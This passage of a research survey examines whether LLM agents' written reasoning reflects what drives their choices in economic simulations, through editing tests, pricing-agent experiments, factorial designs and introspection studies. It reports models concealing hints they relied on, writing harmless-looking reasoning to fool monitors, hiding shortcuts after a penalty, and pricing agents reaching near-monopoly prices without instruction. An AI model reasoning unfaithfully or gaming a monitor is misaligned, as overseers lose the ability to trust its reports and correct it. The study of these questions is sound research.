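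The sample is also unclear. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions, but the headline violation rate of 76.7% comes from 30 pieces of reasoning, and dividing 30 cases into three groups can't produce the percentages in the table. The contrast between mathematics and well-known facts is more believable than any single figure because Lanham and colleagues found much the same contrast. Dana's decision could resemble either kind of question. Working out how a $200 increase affects her budget takes some arithmetic, but "rates up, spending down" is the sort of textbook fact that a model can recall regardless of the first sentence of its reasoning.

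### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Editing the reasoning can't reveal an influence that the reasoning never mentions. To find one, researchers change the prompt instead and check whether the reasoning mentions the change. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the position.

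Yanda Chen and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2025 on reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. They put a hint suggesting an answer in the prompt and examined cases where the model adopted that answer. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases where a reasoning model wrote that it saw no hints in the question when a hint had influenced its answer.

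How often a model mentions hints depends heavily on the test. James Chua and Owain Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned them 59% of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model. *Lie to Me* (2026), which apparently uses the same data as Young's comparison of ways to measure faithfulness, reports 74.8% for R1. The studies used different questions, hints and methods of judging, so none of their figures for R1 is a general measure of its faithfulness.

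*Lie to Me* also separates the working from the final answer that a user normally sees, and the gap is striking:

| Model | Hint acknowledged in the working | Hint acknowledged in the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |

An economist who saves only the final answers of simulated traders could therefore lose most of the evidence about why they decided as they did. Training can also make the written reasoning a less accurate record of those decisions. Barez and colleagues cite work by Bowen Baker and colleagues, who found that when a model's reward depends on how its reasoning looks to a monitor, it learns to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies. Google reported in October 2026, in *Developing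 Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, that after a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Swapping in reasoning written for a different signal

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that omitting a hint does not always make reasoning unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that influenced a decision, so an explanation may be incomplete without being false. They also tested whether reasoning that doesn't mention a hint still passes on its influence. To do this, they took the reasoning a model wrote with the hint and pasted it into the same prompt with the hint removed.

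The same swap works for an economic signal. Suppose the researcher collects the café agent's reasoning when the rival charges $4 and when it charges $3.60, then tries all four combinations of price and reasoning. These are invented chances that the agent lowers its price:

| | Reasoning written at $4 | Reasoning written at $3.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival charges $4 | 5% | 20% |
| Rival charges $3.60 | 25% | 60% |

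The direct effect of the signal is what the rival's price does when the reasoning stays the same. The indirect effect is what the reasoning does when the price stays the same:

direct effect = 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20

indirect effect = 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15

The total effect is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, which is 0.20 more than the two effects added together. The extra 0.20 appears only when the lower price and the reasoning about it occur together. A large direct effect means that the signal reaches the decision without passing through the written reasons.

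Zaman and Srivastava ran this test mainly on three small models from the Llama and Gemma families. When the hint was a sentence attributing an answer to a Stanford professor, the indirect effect was above zero for every model and set of questions, even though the researchers had selected reasoning that didn't mention the professor. This suggests that the reasoning contributed to the answer in many cases. When the hint was an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, the direct effect was generally larger. However, only 36% of the mentions of the hint that their program detected were genuine, and it detected only 31% of the genuine ones, so some of the selected reasoning may have mentioned the professor.

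They also gave the models 16 attempts at each question. Gemma had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, which they take as a sign that single explanations are often just incomplete. But a model that mentions the professor in only 13% of its attempts would also reach 89%, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89, and a reader of a simulation's transcript, who sees only one attempt, would usually find no mention of the professor.

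An indirect effect also doesn't guarantee that an explanation is informative. Suppose the rival's price cut leads the café agent to write that customers want cheaper coffee in January, and that sentence then leads it to lower its price. The sentence influenced the decision, but an economist who reads it will think that the season mattered and the rival did not, and will miss the competitive effect the study is about.

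### Asking for the decision first

A simpler test uses no edited text. The researcher asks half of the agents to explain and then decide, and the other half to do the reverse. Only the first group's written reasons can influence its decisions. If the decisions have the same distribution in both groups, writing the reasons first probably made little difference. If the explanations also look the same, a reader can't tell from the text which ones could have influenced a decision.

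In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) compared procedures of this kind for language models that judge summaries. In the basic procedure, the judge chose the better of two summaries and justified its choice. In the alternative, it first wrote notes on each summary, with quotations from the source. Once the notes were fixed, it scored the summaries using only those notes, then ranked them. The researchers also swapped the labels that showed whether a language model or an older program had written each summary, without changing the texts. If a judge relied on the texts, the swap would not affect its judgments.

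Under the basic procedure, verdicts and explanations changed when the labels did. Both were markedly more stable when the notes were fixed before the verdict. This suggests that evidence written before a decision can constrain it, but the alternative procedure also required quotations and split the task into stages, either of which could have helped.

Asking a reasoning model for its decision first is not enough, because it may reason at length before it writes the first word of its answer. The researcher has to switch that reasoning off. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) compares Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B with reasoning on and off, in a task that required weighing sources of information. All four models responded to how sound a source's methods seemed, but hardly to whether its statistics were possible. On the study's index, sources with impossible statistics scored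 within 0.03 of sources with valid ones, with or without reasoning, so reasoning neither caused this insensitivity nor removed it. Reasoning did lower Qwen's score for barely presented sources by 0.14. A simulated investor who reads company reports could likewise fail to account for impossible figures and still write a careful paragraph about them.

### Pricing agents and the fear of price wars

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, last revised August 2026) gives the fullest economic example. Two agents, both running a 2023 version of GPT-4, set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent sees its production cost, its own recent sales and profits, and both firms' prices for up to 100 rounds. It also sees two notes it wrote to itself in the previous round, one for plans and one for insights. It then writes down its thoughts, replaces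 the notes, and sets a price. The agents can't communicate, and nobody asks them to collude.

With a production cost of 1, firms that think only about the current round would both charge 1.47 and earn 22.3 each. A monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92 and earn 33.8 from each. Separate firms charging 1.92 have a reason to undercut each other, because under the demand formula that Fish and colleagues use, a firm that drops to 1.80 while its rival stays at 1.92 earns about 38.7 in that round. High prices can last only if something discourages undercutting, such as the fear that the rival will retaliate.

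Fish and colleagues tested two prompts, running each 21 times. In both, they instructed the agent to seek the highest long-run profit. In the first, they added that it should avoid actions that "undermine profitability", and in the second, that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices were above 1.47 with both prompts, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

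The agents' plans contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. A program that compares meanings classed 221 of these as closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and 60% of the 221 came from agents with the profitability prompt. So the agents that charged more also wrote more about avoiding price wars, but this is only a correlation.

To test for a causal link, Fish and colleagues used a method they call implantation. They took three sentences from the agents' own plans, including a warning to "avoid constantly undercutting the competitor prices to protect profit margins". They then rewound each run to a round between the 2nd and the 13th, replaced one agent's plans with one of these sentences, erased its insights, and had it set the price again. With 42 runs, two agents, 12 rounds and three sentences, this gave 3,024 new prices to compare with the originals.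 They later did the same with four sentences in favour of undercutting. The table shows the average change in price:

| Implanted plan | All runs | Profitability prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

Each change is about 4% of the monopolist's markup of 0.92, though Fish and colleagues put it at roughly 5%. They acknowledge that the agent also lost its other notes, which could have moved the price by itself. But it lost those notes in both experiments, so the difference between the two rows better measures the sentences' effect. That difference is 0.077, about a sixth of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices, and it is similar for the two prompts (0.070 and 0.083).

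This is good evidence that what an agent writes in its plans affects its next price. Reasoning text in a simulation is also most likely to matter in such notes. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, point out that agents store their reasoning and reread it, so an unsupported claim can influence many later decisions.

The implant experiment is weaker evidence that a fear of price wars explains the high prices in the original runs. Fewer than three sentences in a thousand mentioned price wars, and the experiment tested only early rounds, when the agents had little price history. Fish and colleagues suggest that agents with the profitability prompt are disposed to avoid price wars even when they don't write about them, but editing the text can't test for a disposition that never appears in it.

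One of Fish and colleagues' robustness checks also counts against a close link between stated reasoning and price. They ran a version of the undercutting prompt which said that early profits are better than later ones. Plans written under this version were 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars, but the average price barely differed (1.685, compared with 1.689 under the original prompt). Perhaps the concern pushed prices up while the preference for early profits pushed them down, as their comments imply, but they didn't test this by implanting sentences.

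The agents may also have exaggerated the risk of a price war. In later rounds with the profitability prompt, when the rival's price was 0.10 lower, an agent's next price was only about 0.01 lower on average. A plan's warning of a price war can therefore be the real reason the agent kept its price up, even if a price war was unlikely.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment on GPT-5.2 with the profitability prompt. The average price was 1.79, still well above the competitive level. They report no implantation test on that model, so it isn't known whether its plans influence its prices in the same way.

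### Objections to editing the text

Barez and colleagues warn that an edited text may be unlike anything the model would write. The model may then behave erratically because the text is strange, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the deleted reason mattered. Borrowing sentences from other runs, as Fish and colleagues did, reduces this risk, but replacing a page of notes with a single sentence still produces an unusual text.

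Instead of editing the café agent's reasoning, the researcher can sample it 1,000 times for the same signal and compare the decisions in runs that mention a price war with those in runs that don't. Because the prompt is identical, only chance determines which reasoning the model writes. But texts that mention a price war will also differ from the rest in other ways, so she still can't be sure which sentence mattered.

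An unchanged decision can be just as misleading. The chatbot that Lanham and colleagues tested got 96% of the easy science questions right without any reasoning, so few edits could have changed its answers. Barez and colleagues add that a model may reach the same answer by several routes at once, and when an edit blocks one, another takes over. Fish and colleagues' agents provide an example. In runs with a single firm, they erased the agent's notes between rounds and counted how often it still settled on the best price:

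| Notes erased | Runs that reached the best price |
|---|---|
| None | 12 of 12 |
| Insights | 12 of 12 |
| Plans | 11 of 12 |
| Both | 6 of 12 |

Someone who erased one note at a time would have concluded that neither mattered, so it helps to alter several reasons together as well as separately. It also helps to choose signals for which the agent's decision is close. If the café agent lowers its price in 99% of runs whatever it writes, the test reveals little about its reasoning on days when the choice is harder.

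Text can also affect a decision through something other than its meaning. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained for the purpose solved more problems when they first wrote a row of dots, presumably because this let them do more computation. Lanham and colleagues tested for this effect in their chatbot by replacing its reasoning with dots, and accuracy didn't improve. Accuracy stayed about the same when another model paraphrased the reasoning, so the benefit didn't depend on the exact wording either.

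In a pricing simulation, a more likely problem is that the agent responds to a number in the implanted sentence instead of its meaning. If the sentence contains "$3.60", the agent may move towards that price whatever the sentence recommends. Fish and colleagues implanted two sets of sentences that contained no prices, and the two sets moved prices in opposite directions, each in line with its meaning.

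An explanation can come after the decision and still be accurate, as Lanham and colleagues note, and this is the hardest objection to answer by editing text. A model might decide on a spending cut because of the mortgage before it writes anything, and then correctly give the mortgage as its reason. Reversing or deleting that sentence would not change the decision, even though the explanation was true. An explanation given afterwards can also be false. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate from something like a lookup table with other calculations, but when asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying digits, the method taught in school.

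Most economists can't trace a model's internal computations, but they can change the circumstance given in the explanation, as in the test that made Dana a renter. If she doesn't cut her spending when she has no mortgage, the explanation may well be right, even though editing it doesn't change her decision.

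## Comparing stated reasons with the weights that choices reveal

Making Dana a renter tests a single reason, but an agent usually receives several signals at once and cites one or two of them in its explanation. To check whether it cited the ones that influenced its decision most, a researcher needs to know how much each signal mattered. She can estimate this by varying all the signals independently and recording many decisions. This is hard to do with historical data, because prices, interest rates and unemployment tend to move together, but in a simulation she chooses the combinations herself.

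### Eight versions of one prompt

Suppose an agent forecasts next year's inflation from three signals: grocery inflation (2% or 10%), the interest rate (3% or 5%) and unemployment (4% or 6%). Two values of three signals make eight prompts, which statisticians call a 2×2×2 factorial design. The researcher runs each prompt 30 times with a blank memory, and asks for a forecast and then for the most important reason behind it. These are the invented average forecasts, in percent:

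| Grocery inflation | Interest rate | Unemployment 4% | Unemployment 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 2% | 5% | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 3% | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 5% | 4.8 | 4.4 |

The forecasts average 4.5% for the four prompts with expensive groceries and 2.9% for the other four, so grocery prices move the forecast by 1.6 points. The same subtraction gives 0.2 points for the interest rate and −0.4 for unemployment. Yet the interest rate appears as the reason in 70% of the 240 explanations, groceries in 20% and unemployment in 10%.

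A regression gives the same estimates and extends to larger designs:

forecast = b₀ + b₁G + b₂R + b₃U + error

G is 1 when grocery inflation is high and 0 when it is low, and R and U are coded the same way for the interest rate and unemployment. Here b₁ is 1.6, b₂ is 0.2 and b₃ is −0.4. If the effect of one signal might depend on another, the researcher adds a product such as b₄ × G × R. For a choice between two options, she uses a logistic regression, in which a similar sum determines the probability of choosing the first one.

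The weights depend on how far she moved each signal. She raised grocery inflation by eight points and the interest rate by only two, so the effects per point are 0.2 and 0.1, a much smaller gap than the one between 1.6 and 0.2. The right reason can also differ between prompts. Compared with the prompt in which all three signals are low, the interest rate made the largest difference in only one of the eight prompts, the one where no other signal had changed. An accurate agent might therefore name the interest rate in 30 of the 240 explanations, but not in 168.

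### Sharing out a joint effect

Some signals have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose another agent puts inflation at 2% when grocery and energy prices are both flat, 5% when only groceries rise, 3% when only energy rises, and 8% when both do. Groceries alone add 3 points and energy alone adds 1, but together they add 6.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a rule for dividing up such a total. It takes the signals in every possible order and averages what each one adds when its turn comes:

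φ(k) = Σ [|S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K!] × [g(S and k) − g(S)]

K is the number of signals, S is a set of signals already switched on (possibly empty), and g is the agent's answer. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out signal k. Two signals can be switched on in only two orders. Groceries add 3 points if they come first and 5 if they come second, so their Shapley value is the average, 4. Energy adds 1 point if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its value is 2. The two values add up to the full 6 points.

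With three signals, the formula gives a weight of 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains only one of the other two signals, and 1/3 when it contains both. The number of combinations doubles with each extra signal, so the method suits prompts with a few distinct pieces of information.

### The Bank of England's synthetic respondents

In *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026) applied Shapley values to a simulated version of the Bank of England's household survey. They had the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo play the 2,111 people surveyed in November 2022 and the 4,472 surveyed in February 2023. Each prompt gave a respondent's age, sex, income, housing, class, education, work and region, followed by recent inflation rates for food, restaurants, energy and everything else, and a question about how prices had changed over the past year. The answer options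 ranged from falling prices to a rise of more than 15% and appeared in a random order for each respondent.

Anesti and colleagues used direct questions to check that the model, whose training data ended in September 2021, had no information about the inflation surge that followed. It gave the correct inflation figure for February 2021, but answered that it had none for February 2023. Later OpenAI models would have spoiled the experiment, because when the prompt contained no price information, the average answer rose by about three points for each year later a model was released, even among models with the same stated cutoff.

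In February 2023 official inflation was 9.2% and households' average answer was about 8.6%. At a temperature of zero the agents averaged 10.8%, compared with 3.2% when the prompt left out the price signals. At a temperature of 1.5 their average fell to 9.4% and the spread of their answers came close to the human spread. But noise can produce this kind of match, and each agent's answer was almost uncorrelated with that of the person it was playing (−0.01 at the high temperature and 0.03 at zero).

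Anesti and colleagues calculated the Shapley values at a temperature of zero and treated food and restaurants as one signal. The table compares their results with a benchmark that multiplies each category's inflation rate by its share of household spending. All contributions are in percentage points.

| Signal | Inflation rate in the prompt | Share of spending | Benchmark contribution | Effect when varied alone | Shapley value |
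|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and restaurants | 17% and 9.8% | 17% | 2.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Energy | 88% | 4% | 3.6 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Everything else | 5% | 79% | 3.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The three Shapley values add up to 10.7, which is consistent with the average answer of 10.8. The paper gives their total as 11.73, apparently by mistake. Food accounts for more than half of the agents' perceived inflation but only about a quarter of the benchmark. Energy has a larger effect in the Shapley column than when it varies alone, because high energy prices mattered more when food prices were also high.

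People also overreact to food prices. When Anesti and colleagues regressed past survey averages on the same components, each extra point of food and restaurant inflation raised households' perceived inflation by about 0.3 points, although food and restaurants make up only 17% of spending. The agents' figure was 0.68 in the range where they responded steadily, so they erred in the same direction as people, but their response was about twice as large. The training cutoff doesn't rule out recall of this pattern, because economists had documented households' sensitivity to grocery prices before 2021.

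The agents also resembled people in how their perceptions of inflation varied with income, housing and class, but they differed from people in how those perceptions varied with age. Respondents aged 55 to 64 put inflation 5.0 points higher than those aged 16 to 24, other things being equal, while the agents playing them put it 0.4 points lower. Official estimates suggest that the older group did experience slightly lower inflation. The agents were closer to the truth, which is a fault in a simulation of what people believe. The agents also expected inflation of 5.4% in five years' time, compared with about 3.9% among households.

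Anesti and colleagues conclude that the model has no consistent idea of consumer price inflation. It hardly reacted to inflation in "everything else" between 0% and 2%, but reacted steadily above 2%. Very high food inflation sometimes lowered its answer. They warn that their results may not carry over to other models, and that agreement with national averages doesn't justify decisions about particular demographic groups.

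They had no explanations from the agents to compare with the weights, because the prompt ended with the words "no explanation". It would be easy to ask for a reason after the answer. The most striking number in the prompt was the 88% rise in energy prices, so an agent could easily write that energy bills had driven its answer, and a reader would believe it. The Shapley values suggest that food mattered more than twice as much as energy.

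### Household and CEO agents

Wang and Liu used a smaller design to study how agents update a forecast. Each agent played either a 35-year-old managing a household's finances or the chief executive of a firm. They told the agent that it had expected its income or profits to grow by 3%, then reported a 5% rise or fall in its own income or its firm's performance and a 5% rise or fall in national GDP. They tested three models with both personas and all four combinations of news, running each case 30 times for a total of 720 trials.

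The theory behind the study is the Kalman filter, a rule for revising an estimate that gives each new signal more weight the more reliable it is. Wang and Liu estimated the weights with a regression:

new forecast = b₁ × prior + b₂ × own news + b₃ × national news + b₄ × own news × national news + error

| Agent | Prior | Own news | National news | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, household | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.54 | −0.02 |
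| Gemini 1.5 Flash, household | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3, household | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.39 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o, CEO | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.60 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, CEO | 0.86 | 1.03 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3, CEO | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.00 |

The weights on the two kinds of news are the reliable part of this table, except for those of Gemini's CEOs, which don't match the average forecasts published for the same agents. Agents gave more weight to their own news than to national news, though the difference was negligible for DeepSeek's households. Wang and Liu also conclude that CEOs pay more attention than households to the national economy. But CEOs also put more weight than households on their own news, and with DeepSeek, national news made up a smaller share of the total weight for CEOs than for households.

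The weight on the prior means much less, because the prior was 3% in every trial and its weight therefore reflects only the average forecast. GPT-4o's households forecast 1.4% on average over the four combinations, and 1.4 divided by 3 is about 0.48. An agent that ignored the prior and was a little pessimistic would get the same figure. Wang and Liu test whether the weights add up to one, as they would for a rational forecaster in their model, but this test isn't very informative either, because the sum includes the weight on the prior.

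The interaction is also hard to interpret. Wang and Liu say that a second signal weakens the agent's trust in the first, but they never tested either signal alone. On average, GPT-4o's households gave their own news a weight of 0.58 when the national news was good and 0.73 when it was bad.

Wang and Liu fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,000 examples that they describe as following a rational rule, with weights of 0.4 on the prior, 0.4 on own news and 0.2 on national news. In the household role, the model's weight on own news fell from 1.02 to 0.42 and its weight on national news fell from 0.62 to 0.22, both close to their targets. Its weight on the prior rose from 0.38 to 0.95, well past the target of 0.4. They take this as a sign that some irrationality survives training.

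A simpler explanation may be that the training examples gave the prior full weight. In the published forecasts, the fine-tuned household always answered 6% when both signals were good. The stated rule gives 4.2%, but giving the prior full weight yields 3 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6%. The household's answers to the two mixed combinations also fit this second formula.

Unlike the Bank of England's respondents, these agents explained their forecasts, because each reply had to include a rationale after the forecast. Wang and Liu write that this gives insight into the agents' subjective weighting, but they report no analysis of the rationales and never compare them with the estimated weights. The 720 texts would allow that comparison without any new model calls. For instance, DeepSeek's households gave practically equal weight to their two kinds of news. If most of them wrote that a family's own income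 matters far more than GDP, their rationales would describe how a sensible household might think, rather than how they weighted the news in their own forecasts.

### Explanations that misstate what mattered

Other researchers have made this comparison, mostly outside economics. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the 26-year-old woman over the 54-year-old man in 74% of 100 trials and gave reasons such as her problem-solving skills. When they swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of trials and cited her age and experience, but none of its explanations in either version mentioned sex.

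Their method repeats this test for every concept in a question. One language model lists the concepts and rewrites the question to change or remove each of them, and the model under test answers all the versions, 50 times each. A concept's causal effect is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers before and after the change. Its explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that present it as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two:

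faithfulness = correlation(causal effects, explanation-implied effects)

In the invented forecasting example, the causal effects of groceries, interest rates and unemployment are 1.6, 0.2 and 0.4 points of inflation, and their stated weights are 20%, 70% and 10%. The correlation between the effects and the stated weights is −0.48.

Matton and colleagues scored three models on 30 questions designed to expose social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams:

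| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The oldest model has the highest scores, but the uncertainty is too large to rank the three. GPT-3.5's score of 0.75 has a 90% interval from 0.42 to 1.00. Individual cases are more informative. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect.

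In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and two smaller open models using a method closer to the factorial design. The models chose between two drugs, policies or software packages that differed on four attributes, such as a drug's safety and efficacy, and named the attribute that mattered most. A logistic regression fitted to other choices predicted 80.4% of these decisions. In 61.0% of cases, the model named the same attribute that the regression identified as the main driver.

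This agreement with the regression is less impressive than it sounds. An agent that always names some attribute on which its chosen option is better will often be right by luck, because there may be only one or two such attributes. By a rough count that assumes evenly drawn attribute levels, such an agent would have matched the regression about half the time.

Some of the mismatches were also near-ties. When the top two attributes had similar weights, the attribute the model named differed from the regression's top attribute in 42% of cases, compared with only 11% when one attribute clearly dominated. To see which was right, Freedman and Toni took 314 mismatches and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the regression's top attribute changed the decision in 59% of cases, and removing the one the model named changed it in 36%. The stated reasons in these mismatches were therefore usually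 not the main ones, but many still mattered.

### Can a model know its own weights?

An agent can describe its weights correctly without any knowledge of itself. If it chooses groceries using the same weights as most people, it can describe them from common knowledge about people, just as outsiders could guess what Nisbett and Wilson's participants would report. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ruled this out by giving models preferences that nobody could guess.

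Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 characters, each making a different type of purchase. Macbeth, for instance, was choosing between flats. Each character had random weights between −100 and 100 on five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character without stating the weights. They then used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind the models' new choices, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighted each attribute. The table gives the correlations between the reported and estimated weights.

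| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row compares the original models' reports with the weights of the fine-tuned ones, and it confirms that common sense did not help in guessing those weights. For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues tested the models only on characters whose weights had not appeared in the report training. The report training also improved reports about preferences that nobody had instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The best comparable result for people is about 0.80.

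This result is good evidence that a model can report its weights, but not that it uses them to produce the report. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls it the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but points out that fine-tuning may have stored a description of the preferences alongside the preferences. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge the same possibility. If so, the description could stay the same even if the weights changed.

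Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tracked choices and reports during the training of open models from the Qwen3 family. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the choices matched the instilled weights long before the reports did. Early in training, the correlation with those weights was 0.82 for choices and only 0.25 for reports. Later it was 0.92 for choices and 0.83 for reports, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose just as well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

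Atkinson and colleagues also looked for signs that the reports came from the decision process itself. They measured which parts of the added training mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The two sets overlapped more in models that reported accurately (0.34, compared with 0.08 in the others, where 1 would mean the sets were identical).

*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result. The study used a second network to break down Gemma-2-9B's internal activity into recognisable concepts, such as monetary policy or risk aversion, while the model made forecasts from news articles. It describes a "stark disconnect" between the concepts that contributed to the model's answers and the explanations the model wrote. Nobody had trained Gemma to report on itself, and the same is true of ordinary LLM agents.

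### Placebo signals

A placebo signal, like the reworded version of the café agent's reasoning, is a change that shouldn't matter, such as listing the signals in a different order. If swapping the order of the interest rate and the unemployment rate moves the inflation forecast by 0.3 points, a researcher shouldn't give much weight to an interest-rate effect of 0.2 points.

A placebo can also be an irrelevant fact. In two versions of their drug task, Freedman and Toni replaced one attribute with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named these as the decisive attribute in 0.3% of cases or fewer, and they were rarely decisive in the regression either. The models passed this test, but it covers only irrelevant content, not irrelevant presentation.

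Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, found that changing the format of a persona greatly changed how often agents cooperated. Two agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a persona that told them to be strategic and maximise their payoff. The persona was a paragraph in one version and a bulleted list with the same meaning in another. The table compares the cooperation rates.

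| Model | Gap in cooperation, percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 1 |

Ye and colleagues call this a butterfly effect, in which small differences grow as agents react to each other, but their data show a large difference even when the opponent never reacts. Against an opponent that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round when its persona was in a table than when it was in a paragraph. That is the full difference between always defecting, which earns 5 points a round, and always cooperating, which earns 3.

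They argue that every claim from a simulation needs robustness checks, and that stronger claims need more. Even when a simulation is used only to suggest hypotheses, researchers should check that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. Causal claims need more checks, and policy claims need the most. They separate changes of presentation from changes of design, such as a different network of contacts, because a result may reasonably depend on the design. A rise in polarisation that appears only in tightly clustered networks is a finding of limited scope, but one that appears only when personas are written with bullet points is an artefact.

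One objection is that every empirical method is sensitive to arbitrary choices. Ye and colleagues reply that other fields have developed routines for dealing with this, and simulation with LLMs has not. Cost is a more practical objection. At the $30 a run that EconAgent cost in 2023, running five wordings 30 times each would have cost $4,500 for one model. Ye and colleagues suggest testing the choices most likely to affect the claim and listing the ones left untested. This is difficult because models differ, and a team that audited only DeepSeek-V3.2 would have concluded that the format of a persona is harmless.

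An agent that defects because its persona was presented in a table is very unlikely to give that as its reason, just as models followed the hints without mentioning them.

### What a list of weights leaves out

The weights that choices reveal depend on context. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) treats a buyer's weights on price and quality as dependent on the setting, and predicts that presenting jam as a treat rather than a staple will shift a model's attention from price to quality. An agent's weight on grocery prices may likewise change when the prompt describes a recession. An explanation that doesn't match the agent's average weights could therefore still be accurate for the prompt it was given.

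The researcher also can't be sure that her prompt varied only what she meant to vary. When Chen and colleagues told Gemma to be more risk-averse, many unrelated concepts changed along with risk aversion. They also offered it two equally risky projects, one more profitable than the other. Risk aversion should make no difference to that choice, but as the instruction grew stronger, the model switched to the less profitable project. A weight estimated from such a prompt measures the effect of the words, which may differ from the effect of the trait.

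An agent's stated reasons may be more abstract than the signals it responds to. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) distinguishes reporting how something seemed from identifying the cues that made it seem that way. An agent that writes "families are feeling squeezed" may be summarising the grocery figure accurately without naming it. A coder who counts only mentions of groceries will mark this explanation as unfaithful even if the summary is accurate.

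Even a correct list of weights doesn't explain how an agent reached its forecast. Suppose two agents both raise their inflation forecast by 1.6 points when grocery inflation goes from 2% to 10%, and both say that groceries mattered most. One expects higher food prices to push up wages and then other prices. The other moves its forecast towards the largest number in the prompt. Because their weights and stated reasons are the same, they get the same score on every test that compares the two. To tell the agents apart, the researcher has to add information that her eight prompts didn't contain. If she says that grocery prices are higher because of a temporary tax that ends next month, the first agent should bring its forecast most of the way back down, while the second will leave it where it was.
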